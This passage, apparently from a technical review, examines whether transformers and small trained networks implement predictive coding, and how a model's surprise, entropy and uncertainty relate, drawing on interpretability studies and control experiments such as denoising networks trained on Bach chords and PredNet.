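Here A(ℓ) is a matrix that the researcher fits to many examples. Both layers belong to the same token, so the model receives no new input between them. The remainder is what layer ℓ contributed beyond a linear function of its input. It can be large even for an expected word such as *bread*, if the layer computes something new about the sentence. It also exists at the first token of a text, before the model has predicted anything.

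Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, call this remainder layerwise novelty. They gave Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B translated sentence pairs in English and either Romanian or Polish. In most layers, the novelty vectors were more similar across languages than the full activations were, because the subtraction had removed surface details that differ between the languages and kept the more abstract content. This helps describe what a layer computes, but it is not evidence that the layer detected a surprising word.

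### Layers as steps of a running guess

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, much as each step of a predictive-coding network adds a correction to the current estimate. This resemblance alone is weak evidence that transformers carry out predictive coding, because any change can be written as the old state plus a difference. For a closer match, each layer's output would have to reduce an error. A predictive-coding network also reuses its weights at every step, whereas each transformer layer usually has its own. Looped transformers are closer in this respect because they run the same layers several times.

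Corrections should also shrink as a predictive-coding network settles. In the berry example, they halved at every step. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured how far the residual stream moved at each step through Llama 3.1 8B, counting the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer as separate steps. They used the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The distance stayed roughly constant in the early layers and then grew, most steeply in the last third of the model, whereas in a settling network it would shrink.

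Other measurements in the same study look more like settling. The angle between successive residual stream vectors shrank with depth, so the vector turned less even as it grew longer. Fernando and Guitchounts also moved the activations to different points in a two-dimensional summary of the residual stream and let the model continue. In the lower layers, the activations tended to return towards their usual path. That test used a single prompt, and the return does not show that the model is reducing a prediction error.

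A related view is that the layers refine a running guess about the next token. Researchers can follow this guess with the logit lens and the tuned lens. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) uses them to calculate a word's surprise at every layer. If the surprise falls from layer to layer, the readout is getting better at predicting the word. But the readout would improve in almost any trained network, since later layers build on the features that earlier ones computed. In an image classifier that detects lines, then curves, then faces, the final answer also becomes easier to read with each layer, even though the network isn't correcting an earlier guess.

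A single lens that worked equally well at every layer would be stronger evidence for a running guess, because the guess would then have a stable format. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the tuned lens in 2023, found that applying one layer's lens to another layer made the readout somewhat worse, especially when the layers were far apart. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used similar lenses to find which directions carry information about the next token in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. These directions changed with depth in three phases. The middle phase lengthened in proportion to the model's number of layers, while the other two grew slowly.

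Interventions suggest that the prediction starts to control the model's output quite late in the layers. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters problems such as which month comes four months after May. Shifting the activations at the starting month towards those of a different month worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Shifting the activations at the last token towards those of prompts for which the model predicted a different answer worked mainly in the last third, and the switch between the two was sharp. The pattern was the same for days of the week and clock times.

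Haim and McNamee also found that changing only the direction of the last token's vector in late layers altered the answer, while changing only its length had almost no effect in any layer. In ordinary text, but not in shuffled text, residual streams that pointed in similar directions in late layers led to similar next-token distributions.

One of the three models was Llama 3.1 8B, where Fernando and Guitchounts found that the residual stream moves fastest in the last third. The largest changes therefore occur at about the depth where the model forms its prediction, whereas a predictive-coding network in the berry example makes its largest changes at the start. The sharp switch is also hard to reconcile with a guess that improves a little at every layer, although these tasks have only a few possible answers, and open-ended text may be different.

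A more basic problem with treating refinement across layers as error correction is that the layers at *bakes* do not have access to the next word, so they cannot use the actual error to correct the prediction.

A transformer could use its errors at earlier positions, where the next token is already known. An early online discussion of GPT outlined such a design. The first layer makes a rough prediction at every position. Each later layer compares the earlier predictions with the tokens that followed them, then applies the same adjustment at every position to reduce the errors. An adjustment that improves the known cases should also improve the prediction for the token still to come. For example, given *cat – chat, dog – chien, bread –*, if the first layer predicted English descriptions, it would be wrong twice, and the correction would shift the last prediction towards French.

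The connections in a transformer allow predictive coding, provided that each position uses only errors from earlier positions. The participants presented the idea as a hypothesis and had no circuit to support it. A model could get the French word right by recognising the pattern directly from the word pairs, so a correct answer is not evidence for the hypothesis.

### Why the link to backpropagation is about training

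The errors in a predictive-coding network can equal the gradients that backpropagation calculates. Rosenbaum (2021) reviews and extends proofs of this in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss, a measure of how wrong the output was, and calculates a gradient for each layer. The gradient measures how a small change in that layer's activations would affect the loss.

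In this version, each layer predicts the next one up, so predictions run from input to output, the reverse of Rao and Ballard's model. During training, the network receives both an input and the correct answer. At first, the only error is at the output. As the network settles, the error spreads back through the layers until

ε(ℓ) = ε(ℓ+1) J(ℓ+1)

where J(ℓ+1) describes how the output of layer ℓ+1 responds to small changes in its input. Backpropagation uses the same formula. The difference is that settling has changed the activations, so J takes different values, and the errors generally do not match the gradients.

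The errors match the gradients only under the *fixed prediction assumption*, which holds the predictions and J at their values from before settling began. With a step size of 1, the two are then exactly equal after as many steps as there are layers. Rosenbaum shows that the procedure is then backpropagation with some redundant steps, and notes that the assumption does not follow from the standard derivations of predictive coding. Without the assumption, a small network still learned to recognise handwritten digits about as well as with backpropagation, but a larger network trained on colour photographs failed to learn.

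None of this shows that a trained language model's activations contain prediction errors. The errors in the proof depend on the correct answer, which at *bakes* is the next token, which the model has not yet seen. Rosenbaum points out that in an ordinary feedforward pass, a layer's activations contain no information about the deeper layers, the correct answer or the loss.

The gradient of the standard language-model loss with respect to the output scores is p − x, the negative of the error vector in the table above. A trained model could compute this vector one position later with a circuit that compares p and x, but training on such errors does not guarantee that it will.

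Even during training, these errors do not always mark what is surprising. Rosenbaum calculated them for only a few pictures, using the image classifier VGG-19. For a picture of a triceratops that the network had labelled correctly, the errors were largest on the triceratops, because those pixels had the most influence on the loss. But when Rosenbaum labelled a picture of a carousel as a bald eagle, the errors became much larger overall, as a measure of surprise should.

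### Belief propagation as an alternative

A network can combine evidence from lower levels with expectations from higher levels without computing prediction errors. Doshi and colleagues argue that transformers trained on hierarchical data do this by approximating belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up and down a tree.

In a toy language, every sentence consists of two units of the same type, either P P or Q Q. P can be written *a b* or *c d*, and Q can be written *a d* or *c b*. All of these options are equally likely. Suppose a model has read *a b a* and has to predict the next token. The third token could begin either type of unit, so it doesn't determine the next token on its own. But *a b* can only be P, and the two units must match, so the second unit is also P and the next token must be *b*.

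Belief propagation reaches this answer in two stages. Upward messages carry evidence from the tokens to the units and then to the whole sentence. Downward messages carry what the sentence implies back to the missing token. Each message is computed by multiplying and adding probabilities. The algorithm never subtracts a prediction from an input, and it does not record that the third token, which could have been *a* or *c*, had a surprise of 1 bit.

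In the theoretical network that Doshi and colleagues built, the lower layers compute the upward messages and the higher layers compute the downward ones, so the top-down stage does not require connections from higher layers to lower ones. Processing a grammar with L levels takes 2L − 1 steps. Earlier messages stay in the residual stream until a later layer uses them, whereas predictive coding passes on only the part of the signal that was not predicted.

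Doshi and colleagues tested the account on eight-layer transformers trained on two artificial languages that shared their abstract rules but not their surface rules. The grammars had four levels, so the theory required seven steps. Each layer's activations gave good linear predictions of the messages expected at about that depth. The match was better when used messages faded by half at each step in the theory than when they were deleted at once. As the amount of training data increased, the transformers' loss fell in stages, with plateaus at the values calculated for belief propagation using only some of the grammar's levels.

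The evidence has gaps. Linear prediction shows that the messages are present, but it doesn't show that the transformers use them. The transformers did not always learn both stages. When every sentence has a tree of the same shape, a shortcut can replace the downward stage with a single final step, and the activations of some transformers fitted this shortcut better. Transformers trained on trees of varying shape, which are more like natural language, showed both stages. For large models trained on real text, the support is indirect. Representations of translated sentences are most alike in the middle layers, where the theory places the shared abstract content, but other theories could predict that too.

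Belief propagation also has no variable for surprise, so it does not by itself explain the signal that G. and Lindsey found. A model could form its predictions this way and still compare them with the actual next tokens.

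## How surprise relates to uncertainty in theory

If a language model compares each token with its earlier prediction and carries the result as a surprise signal, that signal can reflect the model's uncertainty only as far as surprise itself does. Surprise equals entropy on average, provided that the tokens follow the model's own distribution.

Write p(x) for the probability the model gives to token x, and q(x) for how often x really follows in that context. Then

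entropy of the model = H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

average surprise = −Σ q(x) log₂ p(x)

The formulas differ only in how they weight each token's surprise. When a model samples its next token from its own distribution, q and p are the same, so average surprise equals entropy. This is true of every model, including a very bad one. When the text comes from somewhere else, adding and subtracting log₂ q(x) splits the average into two parts:

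average surprise = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x) + Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)] = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the true entropy, the average surprise that even a perfect model would have. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this divergence as the part of the loss that a model could still avoid.

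If a model gives *bread* a probability of 0.9 and *cakes* 0.1, *bread* has a surprise of 0.152 bits and *cakes* 3.322 bits. The model's entropy is 0.469 bits.

| True frequencies of *bread* and *cakes* | Average surprise | Excess over the model's entropy | True entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 1.737 | 1.268 | 1.000 | 0.737 |
| 100/0 | 0.152 | −0.317 | 0 | 0.152 |

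In the 50/50 case, the excess is the sum of the divergence (0.737 bits) and the 0.531 bits by which the model's entropy falls short of the true entropy. Unlike the divergence, which is never negative, the excess is negative when the model is less confident than it should be.

A researcher can calculate the excess for any text, but usually not the divergence, because most contexts occur only once, followed by just one of the tokens that could have come next. *ProbabilityBench* avoids this problem by using simulated cases whose true probabilities are known from how Dai and colleagues built them. In ordinary text, high surprise can mean that the text is unusual or that the model failed to anticipate something predictable, as *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) points out.

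When a model samples text from its own distribution, its average surprise is guaranteed to match its entropy, so the match is not evidence of calibration. Comparing the entropy on generated text with the surprise on human text is more informative. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that GPT-2's average surprise on human text was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely words. On its own text, its entropy rose to the equivalent of 61.2 words, a difference of about 1.4 bits per word. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that the entropy of newer models, with up to 72 billion parameters, also rose as they generated more text. Further training to follow instructions lowered the entropy, by too much in some large models, and increased the surprise on human text.

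Many systems also favour likely tokens instead of sampling directly from the distribution. If the model in the table always writes *bread*, its surprise is 0.152 bits each time, below its entropy of 0.469 bits, even if its probabilities are exactly right.

### Why zero excess does not prove calibration

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, treat entropy as a model's own forecast of its loss, and show that the forecast can be right when the prediction is wrong. With two possible tokens, let p and q now stand for the predicted and true probability of *bread*. Then

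average excess = (p − q) log₂ [p / (1 − p)]

If p is one half, the logarithm is zero. Both tokens have a surprise of 1 bit, which equals the entropy, so the excess is zero even if *bread* follows 90 per cent of the time.

Errors in different contexts can also cancel. Suppose the model always gives *bread* a probability of 0.9, but *bread* follows every time in half of the contexts and 80 per cent of the time in the other half. The average excess is −0.317 bits in the first half and +0.317 bits in the second, so it is zero overall. This model would also pass an ordinary calibration test, because *bread* follows 90 per cent of the time overall. It would fail a test of multicalibration, which requires calibration within each of a chosen set of groups, if the groups separated the two kinds of context.

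### The parallel with squared errors

Predictive coding usually works with continuous quantities and bell-curve noise. If a network predicts a value with an expected variance of σ² and the error turns out to be ε, then, using natural logarithms,

surprise = ½ ε²/σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

entropy = ½ + ½ ln(2πσ²)

surprise − entropy = ½ (ε²/σ² − 1)

When the prediction is unbiased and the expected variance σ² is correct, the squared error ε² averages σ², so the ratio ε²/σ² averages one and the excess averages zero. If the errors have twice the expected variance, the ratio averages two. As with tokens, the ratio can average one even when the expected variance is too large in some contexts and too small in others.

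In the berry example, the animal's prediction of its eye's reading has a variance of 5, which is 4 for the berry's size plus 1 for the eye's noise. If the reading is 10 millimetres instead of the predicted 6, the squared error is 16 and its ratio to the variance is 16/5, or 3.2. With the less reliable eye, the variance would be 8 and the same reading would give a ratio of 2.

These formulas also show why surprise alone is a poor candidate for a precision-weighted error. Surprise contains both the weighted squared error and a term that grows with the expected variance, so it can be high in a noisy context even if the error is small. Subtracting the entropy removes that term.

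Subtracting entropy from surprise also distinguishes tokens that are equally surprising. *Sunlight* after *The baker bakes* and any token in the evenly spread sixteen-token context both have a surprise of 4 bits. But the entropy before *sunlight* was 1.875 bits, so its excess surprise is 2.125 bits, compared with zero in the other context. A precision-weighted error should also be stronger for *sunlight*, because the prediction before it was more definite.

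Dividing surprise by entropy gives the same order here, 2.13 against 1, but the ratio can become extreme when the model is almost certain. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the unlikely token's surprise is about 870 times the entropy. Subtracting the entropy instead gives a more manageable 9.95 bits.

Neither version is identical to precision weighting. For a bell curve, subtracting entropy from surprise gives the same information as the weighted squared error, but for a distribution over tokens it may not. Decoding surprise and entropy separately and then subtracting one from the other doesn't show that the model itself combines them.

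### Where the link breaks

Entropy is available before a token arrives, but surprise only afterwards. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) uses this difference to separate readers' anticipation of a word from their response to it. In a language model, the activations at *sunlight* can contain both the surprise of that word and the entropy of the prediction for the next one, and the two can differ greatly. For example, the first piece of *photoperiodism* may be very surprising, but after reading it the model may be almost certain about the remaining pieces.

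A model can also make a mistake with little surprise. Suppose it gives *Sydney* a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia and *Canberra* 0.1. If it writes *Sydney*, the surprise is only 0.152 bits, and the rest of the text may never contradict the answer. If it reads *Canberra* in someone else's text, the surprise is 3.322 bits. The probabilities are equally wrong in both cases, but the error signal is large only when the correct word appears.

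A model's sampled answers may all repeat the same mistake, but comparing them with other models' answers can sometimes reveal it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5 per cent of responses that seemed least uncertain based on one model's answers alone. Among these, models disagreed more on the wrong responses than on the right ones. Comparing models can't catch a mistake that they all share.

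The model may be uncertain about wording but not about meaning. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.45 to "10 cents", 0.45 to "$0.10" and 0.1 to "20 cents". The entropy over these three strings is 1.369 bits. Grouping the first two strings as one answer leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.469 bits. The other 0.9 bits are uncertainty about how to write the answer.

Surprise also depends on the choice of unit. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should choose the unit that suits their question, such as a word or a phrase, and add up the probabilities of all the strings that express it. In the example, "10 cents" has a surprise of 1.152 bits as a string but 0.152 bits as an answer. An activation signal could match one value and not the other.

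### Irreducible and knowledge-based uncertainty

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty with a fair coin, which no amount of training would let a model predict correctly more than 50 per cent of the time. More data or training could remove knowledge-based, or epistemic, uncertainty. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a Swedish lake. Uncertainty after *Vänern is the largest lake in* is epistemic, because there is essentially one right continuation. After *Vänern is*, many continuations are natural, so even a perfect model would be uncertain.

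In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) match these two kinds of uncertainty to the two parts of average surprise. The true entropy H(q) is the irreducible part, and the divergence D(q‖p) is the knowledge-based part. In the 50/50 example, H(q) is 1 bit and D(q‖p) is 0.737 bits.

They also prove that nothing calculated from the output distribution alone can separate the two. For the same prediction, whatever it is, the true distribution could be identical to it, which would make the divergence zero, or could put all its weight on the option the model gave the lowest probability, which would make the divergence large.

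Entropy does work as a guide to the divergence when a question has only one right answer. The divergence then equals the surprise of that answer, and high entropy means the right answer can't have a high probability. Low entropy is a weaker guide because the model may be confidently wrong, but confident errors must be rare if its average loss is low.

Tomov and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They measured how often a score correctly ranked two questions by divergence, where guessing would give 0.5. Entropy over meanings scored 0.73 to 0.91 on questions with one right answer, but 0.52 to 0.67 on two sets that included questions with several right answers. Linear probes on the activations at the end of the question scored 0.65 to 0.75 on the single-answer questions and 0.56 to 0.65 on the other two sets.

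For the questions with several answers, they estimated the true distribution from how often each answer occurs with the question's key terms in Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the estimate was 35 per cent heat, 36 per cent fuel and 29 per cent oxygen. A model that always answered oxygen would diverge widely from this distribution without ever being wrong, so the divergence measures how closely a model matches these frequencies rather than how well it avoids mistakes.

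Ahdritz and colleagues got better results from activations by using a larger model as a proxy for the truth. They selected tokens for which LLaMA 7B had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, then trained a linear probe on its activations to predict whether LLaMA 30B was almost certain or had an entropy in the same range. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 when LLaMA 7B's entropy was used as the predictor. A probe trained on Wikipedia reached 0.82 on code.

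These scores leave out intermediate cases, and the task was harder when the researchers included them. The larger model may also lack knowledge, in which case the label wrongly counts the smaller model's uncertainty as irreducible. The result is still compatible with the proof by Tomov and colleagues, which covers output probabilities, not activations.

Gollakota and colleagues prove a related limit for predictions with two outcomes. If a probe predicts a model's loss better than the model's own entropy does, the model is not multicalibrated. Such a probe should therefore improve little on entropy when the model is well calibrated. But the model could still represent which kind of uncertainty it has. A 50/50 prediction about a coin flip and a 50/50 prediction about an unfamiliar fact can both be calibrated, with an average surprise of 1 bit, although only the uncertainty about the fact is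 reducible.

Another approach separates irreducible from knowledge-based uncertainty by comparing several versions of a model. If one version gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, their average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which this method treats as irreducible. It treats the remaining 0.531 bits, which come from disagreement between the versions, as knowledge-based. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that there is no practical way to estimate this disagreement for models as large as language models. The disagreement can also be misleading, because the versions' average may be exactly right even when they disagree.

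Researchers dispute whether the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty makes sense for language models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for the quantities researchers have in mind. The boundary between them also depends on what information the model has. Liang and colleagues give the example of two classes that overlap when a model has one measurement but become separable when it has another.

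Papers use the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) calls the spread of meanings among sampled answers aleatoric, while *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) calls a spread of answers epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) labels confident mistakes epistemic and mistakes where the model admits doubt aleatoric, even though admitted ignorance would normally be the clearest case of epistemic uncertainty. The identity for average surprise avoids this problem only once a researcher has fixed the context and decided what counts as the true distribution.

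### Tests for an uncertainty signal

Any signal that follows surprise will also correlate with the entropy before the token, because entropy is the average surprise the model expects. That correlation is too weak a standard. To count as tracking uncertainty, an error signal should pass these tests:

1. Its timing must fit. Researchers should measure the entropy before the token, the surprise of the token and the entropy of the next prediction separately, then check which of them the signal follows.
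2. Among tokens with the same surprise, the signal must still vary with the earlier entropy. A precision-weighted error should be stronger for *sunlight* than for a token in the sixteen-token context.
3. It must outperform simple predictors such as word frequency. A signal that supposedly adds to the output probabilities must also work among tokens with nearly equal entropy, as the probe by Ahdritz and colleagues did.
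4. It must respond correctly when the true probabilities are known. If a model keeps predicting 90/10 while the text changes from 90/10 to 50/50, a signal for excess surprise should rise from an average of zero to a level corresponding to 1.268 bits.
5. It must hold up within different kinds of context, since opposite errors can cancel in the overall average.
6. If the claim is that it tracks confidence, it must separate right from wrong answers in text the model wrote itself, including answers to which the model gave a high probability.
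7. If the claim is about meaning or fact, the signal must stay about the same when only the wording becomes less predictable, and change when the model becomes less certain of the answer.

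## Tests on small networks with known training

Researchers can check tests for predictive coding on small networks because they choose the training goal and the connections, so they know whether they built in error units or a route for higher layers to send predictions down. If a network built with neither still produces a supposed signature of predictive coding, finding that signature in a language model doesn't establish that the model uses predictive coding. Networks built to carry out predictive coding serve as positive controls. If a test doesn't detect predictive coding in them, a negative result from the same test on a language model isn't evidence against it there.

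### Removing noise from Bach

Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, trained networks to recover the current chord from a noisy sequence of chords, a task that doesn't involve the future. They made the sequences from 700 of Bach's compositions, recording which of the 12 notes of the chromatic scale sounded in each chord and adding random noise. All the networks were single-layer recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next. Gupta and Tabas trained five networks for each combination of 14 noise levels and six sizes, from 8 to 256 units, for a total of 420.

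Memory helped with this task. For a 64-unit network at a noise level of 0.25, the average error was 0.023, compared with 0.040 for a benchmark that received only the current noisy chord. (The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where a silent note is 0 and a sounding note is 1.)

To test whether the networks had also learned to predict, Gupta and Tabas froze them and fitted a linear readout from the state to the next chord. One chord is often a good predictor of the next, so they compared the readout with four more benchmarks.

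| Benchmark | What it uses | What its score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | How often each note occurs overall | Chance level |
| Noisy-chord model | The current chord with noise | What the latest input allows |
| Clean-chord model | The current chord without noise | What perfect noise removal would allow |
| Prediction-trained network | The whole noisy sequence so far | The best score to expect |

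The 64-unit network clearly beat the clean-chord model only at noise levels from 0.15 to 0.4. In that range, its state held information about the next chord that the clean-chord model could not get from the current chord. Gupta and Tabas attribute this range to how much one noisy chord reveals. If each note sounded half the time, independently of the others, one noisy chord would identify all 12 notes more than 99 per cent of the time at noise levels below 0.15, so predictions would add almost nothing. Above 0.4, it would do so less than 27 per cent of the time, and the input is too noisy for a network to learn Bach's patterns.

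Gupta and Tabas then subtracted the readout's prediction from the actual chord. This difference is an analyst-defined residual, an error that the researchers compute but the network may never compute. They compared the residual's squared length with the squared distance that the network's state moved when the chord arrived. In one composition, at a noise level of 0.25, the correlation was 0.85.

A big change of chord would move the state even in a network that predicted nothing, and big changes also tend to produce large errors. Partial correlation removes this shared influence. If r with two subscripts is the correlation between two of the error e, the state update u and the change of chord c, then

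partial correlation of e and u = (r_eu − r_ec × r_uc) / √[(1 − r_ec²)(1 − r_uc²)]

If, for example, the error and the update each had a correlation of 0.9 with the change of chord, a raw correlation of 0.85 between them would shrink to a partial correlation of 0.04 / 0.19, or about 0.21. In the 64-unit networks, the measured partial correlation averaged 0.29 at its peak, at a noise level of 0.4, and was below 0.1 by a noise level of 1.2. At the peak, the prediction error accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the update that the change of chord leaves unexplained.

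The 8-unit networks had substantial partial correlations at every noise level, but no network that small encoded prediction error in the stricter test described next. Gupta and Tabas suspect that these correlations arise because the networks have to represent 12 notes with only 8 units. A response can therefore grow with prediction error without encoding it, even after this correction.

In a stricter test, Gupta and Tabas decoded the whole error vector from the network's state and compared this decoder with one that received the current and previous noisy chords directly. Decoding from the state of 64-unit networks worked better from 0.15 up to, but not including, 0.6. Larger networks showed a similar pattern, but those with fewer than 32 units did not encode the error.

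Decoding is better evidence than the correlation, because it requires the state to contain information about what the network could have expected. But it doesn't show that the network subtracts a prediction from the current chord. If some units hold the current chord x and others hold an earlier prediction p, a linear decoder can give them weights of +1 and −1 and output x − p, even if no unit carries that difference. The benchmark is also lenient, since a recurrent network can remember more than two chords. Gupta and Tabas did not use an intervention to test whether the network uses the error. They also did not compare the signal with the entropy of the readout's predictions, so the study doesn't establish whether the signal tracks uncertainty.

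### Predictions that save energy

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, used a different training goal. Their network had 784 units in a single layer, one for each pixel of a small image. It received handwritten digits in numerical order, starting from a random digit and returning to 0 after 9. Each unit added up its pixel x and the feedback p from the other units:

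a = p + x

Training minimized the average size of a, which stood in for the energy that neurons spend on firing and transmitting signals. The network could not reduce its input, so it could save energy only by learning feedback that cancelled the next image. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the feedback is −0.7, the total is 0.1. If an unexpected digit leaves that pixel dark, the total is −0.7.

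The total is therefore a prediction error, and Ali and colleagues accept that minimising it is equivalent to predicting the negative of the input. It is no surprise, then, that the network learned to predict, but they had not built in separate roles for its units. They classed a unit as a prediction unit if its typical total stayed away from zero at the end of a sequence, and as an error unit if its response changed when a digit appeared out of order. Across ten networks, there were on average 16.7 prediction units and 552 error units. With colour photographs and 3,072 units, the averages were 1.8 and 179.2, and the number of error units varied widely between networks.

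Ali and colleagues then silenced the prediction units. The networks' energy use still fell at the second image, but it did not keep falling over the rest of the sequence. Silencing the same number of other units made little difference. A signal takes two steps to travel to the prediction units and back, so the early saving must have another source. Ali and colleagues attribute it to error units inhibiting one another, and they interpret the slower prediction units as a rudimentary higher level. This is much closer to predictive coding than the Bach result, because the network itself subtracts its predictions, and removing the units that supply them impairs the subtraction.

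The exact training goal matters. When Ali and colleagues penalised only the units' outputs, the networks learned broad inhibition without sharp predictions. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, extended the energy-saving design to two hidden layers with top-down connections. Their network viewed patches of a photograph in the order a person might look at them, and received each eye movement as an input. It learned to inhibit the patch it was about to see. Silencing 22 of its 4,096 units, chosen because they represented where in the picture the eye was pointing, reduced the correlation between its inhibition and the ideal inhibition from 0.46 to 0.05. Networks that Nortmann and colleagues trained to recognise objects, or to give similar representations to patches of the same scene, used more energy and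 didn't learn to represent where the eye was pointing.

*Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* (Zhang, Chitic and Bohté, 2025) describes a three-layer network that produced mismatch responses without separate error neurons. Each neuron had one compartment for input from below and another for feedback from above. The network was trained to classify digits and to keep the voltages of the two compartments close together. Zhang and colleagues then showed it an image while fixing its output to either the right or the wrong digit. The difference between the two responses was larger than in a control network trained only to classify.

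The researchers also made the top-down signal less definite by moving some of its strength from the chosen digit to the others. The mismatch response shrank smoothly in the energy-saving network and barely changed in the control. Precision weighting would produce this pattern, but so would any network in which a weaker top-down signal has a weaker effect. Because the researchers set the uncertainty themselves, the experiment doesn't show that the response tracks the network's own uncertainty.

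### Layered surprise and true predictive-coding networks

In *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with five layers of 700 units. The network received an image of a digit at the bottom and a label at the top, and each layer learned to keep its activity low if the two matched and high if they didn't. This is the reverse of the usual goal in the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer separately, without backpropagation. To classify an image, the researchers tried all ten labels and chose the one that caused the least activity, which was correct 95 per cent of the time.

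The network has no error units, but its training goal directly rewards a strong response to wrong labels. The order in which the layers responded is more informative. Although the label entered at the top, activity after a wrong label rose first in the lower layers and then in the higher ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that a layer changes its activity only after information about the label has passed through it to a lower layer and come back up. A surprise signal that appears first in the lower layers can therefore still depend on information from the top.

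For comparison, Smith and colleagues built a true predictive-coding network with error units. It had no such surprise signal, no difference between matching and mismatched pairs, and no sequence from lower to higher layers. This could mean that a real predictive-coding network can fail a test for surprise, but the missing signal may also be a result of the test. The equations they give for the network hold only the image fixed, so if the label was free to change, the network never faced a mismatch.

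Rosenbaum's test on a picture of a carousel supports that reading. Holding the output at the wrong label, *bald eagle*, increased the errors both in strict predictive coding and in the version that matches backpropagation. The classifier's surprisal was 0.001 bits for *carousel* and 24.7 bits for *bald eagle*. However, this is only one picture, and the classifier learned its weights by backpropagation.

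PredNet, a network built on predictive-coding principles, provides a fuller positive control. In *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018) trained it on video from a car-mounted camera. Each of its four layers has representation units, error units and units that hold the layer's input. After further training it on five pairs of images, they sometimes showed it the first image of a pair followed by the wrong second image. The average response to the wrong image was stronger in every layer. It rose about as much in the input-holding units as in the error units, and less in the representation units. Above the lowest layer, the input comes from the errors in the layer below, so larger errors there also raise activity in the input-holding units. A unit that responds strongly to surprise is therefore not necessarily an error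 unit, even in a network that has them.

PredNet's suppression of responses to long lines also depended partly on feedback. When Lotter and colleagues cut the feedback into the layer that corresponds to the primary visual cortex, the suppression fell by a median of 16 per cent in the error units and 33 per cent in the input-holding units. In Rao and Ballard's simulation, removing feedback eliminated the suppression in most model neurons. The change may be smaller in PredNet because representation units in the same layer can still make predictions. A modest effect of removing feedback is therefore compatible with predictive coding.

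### Which signatures separate the mechanisms

Across these networks, a stronger response to mismatch doesn't line up with either error units or downward connections.

| Network | Separate error units | Connections from higher layers to lower | Stronger response to mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal (Gupta and Tabas) | Not built in | None | Yes, weakly, at moderate noise |
| Energy saving (Ali and colleagues) | Emerged in training | None | Yes |
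| Spiking network (Zhang and colleagues) | None | Yes | Yes |
| Inverted forward-forward (Smith and colleagues) | None | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive-coding network (Smith and colleagues) | Built in | Yes | Not found |
| PredNet (Lotter and colleagues) | Built in | Yes | Yes, in all types of unit |

The survey *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) describes other networks that developed prediction-error responses without any top-down feedback. A response that grows with prediction error (mismatch scaling) therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Decoding the error doesn't show this either, since the decoder itself may subtract the prediction from the input.

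Evidence that a network subtracts its predictions internally would rule out more of the alternatives, but the single-layer network of Ali and colleagues does this without a built-in hierarchy. Evidence that removing a higher layer's prediction changes the error in a lower layer would rule out single-layer designs, but not networks like those of Zhang and Smith, whose mismatch responses also rely on signals from higher layers.

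Testing for both signatures together is more useful. In predictive coding, expected content should disappear from the upward signal, remain readable in separate representation units, and return to the upward signal when the higher layer's prediction is removed. The spiking network should fail this test because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, its layers send each other predictions, not errors. In the forward-forward network, information about the digit faded from the activations after a matching label arrived, as subtraction would require. But it faded in every layer, and the network has no separate units for retaining it.

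An untrained copy of the network is another useful control. PredNet responded more to caricatured faces than to average ones even with random weights, probably because caricatures have higher contrast and sharper edges. Training on faces strengthened the effect, and only that increase can come from learned expectations.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

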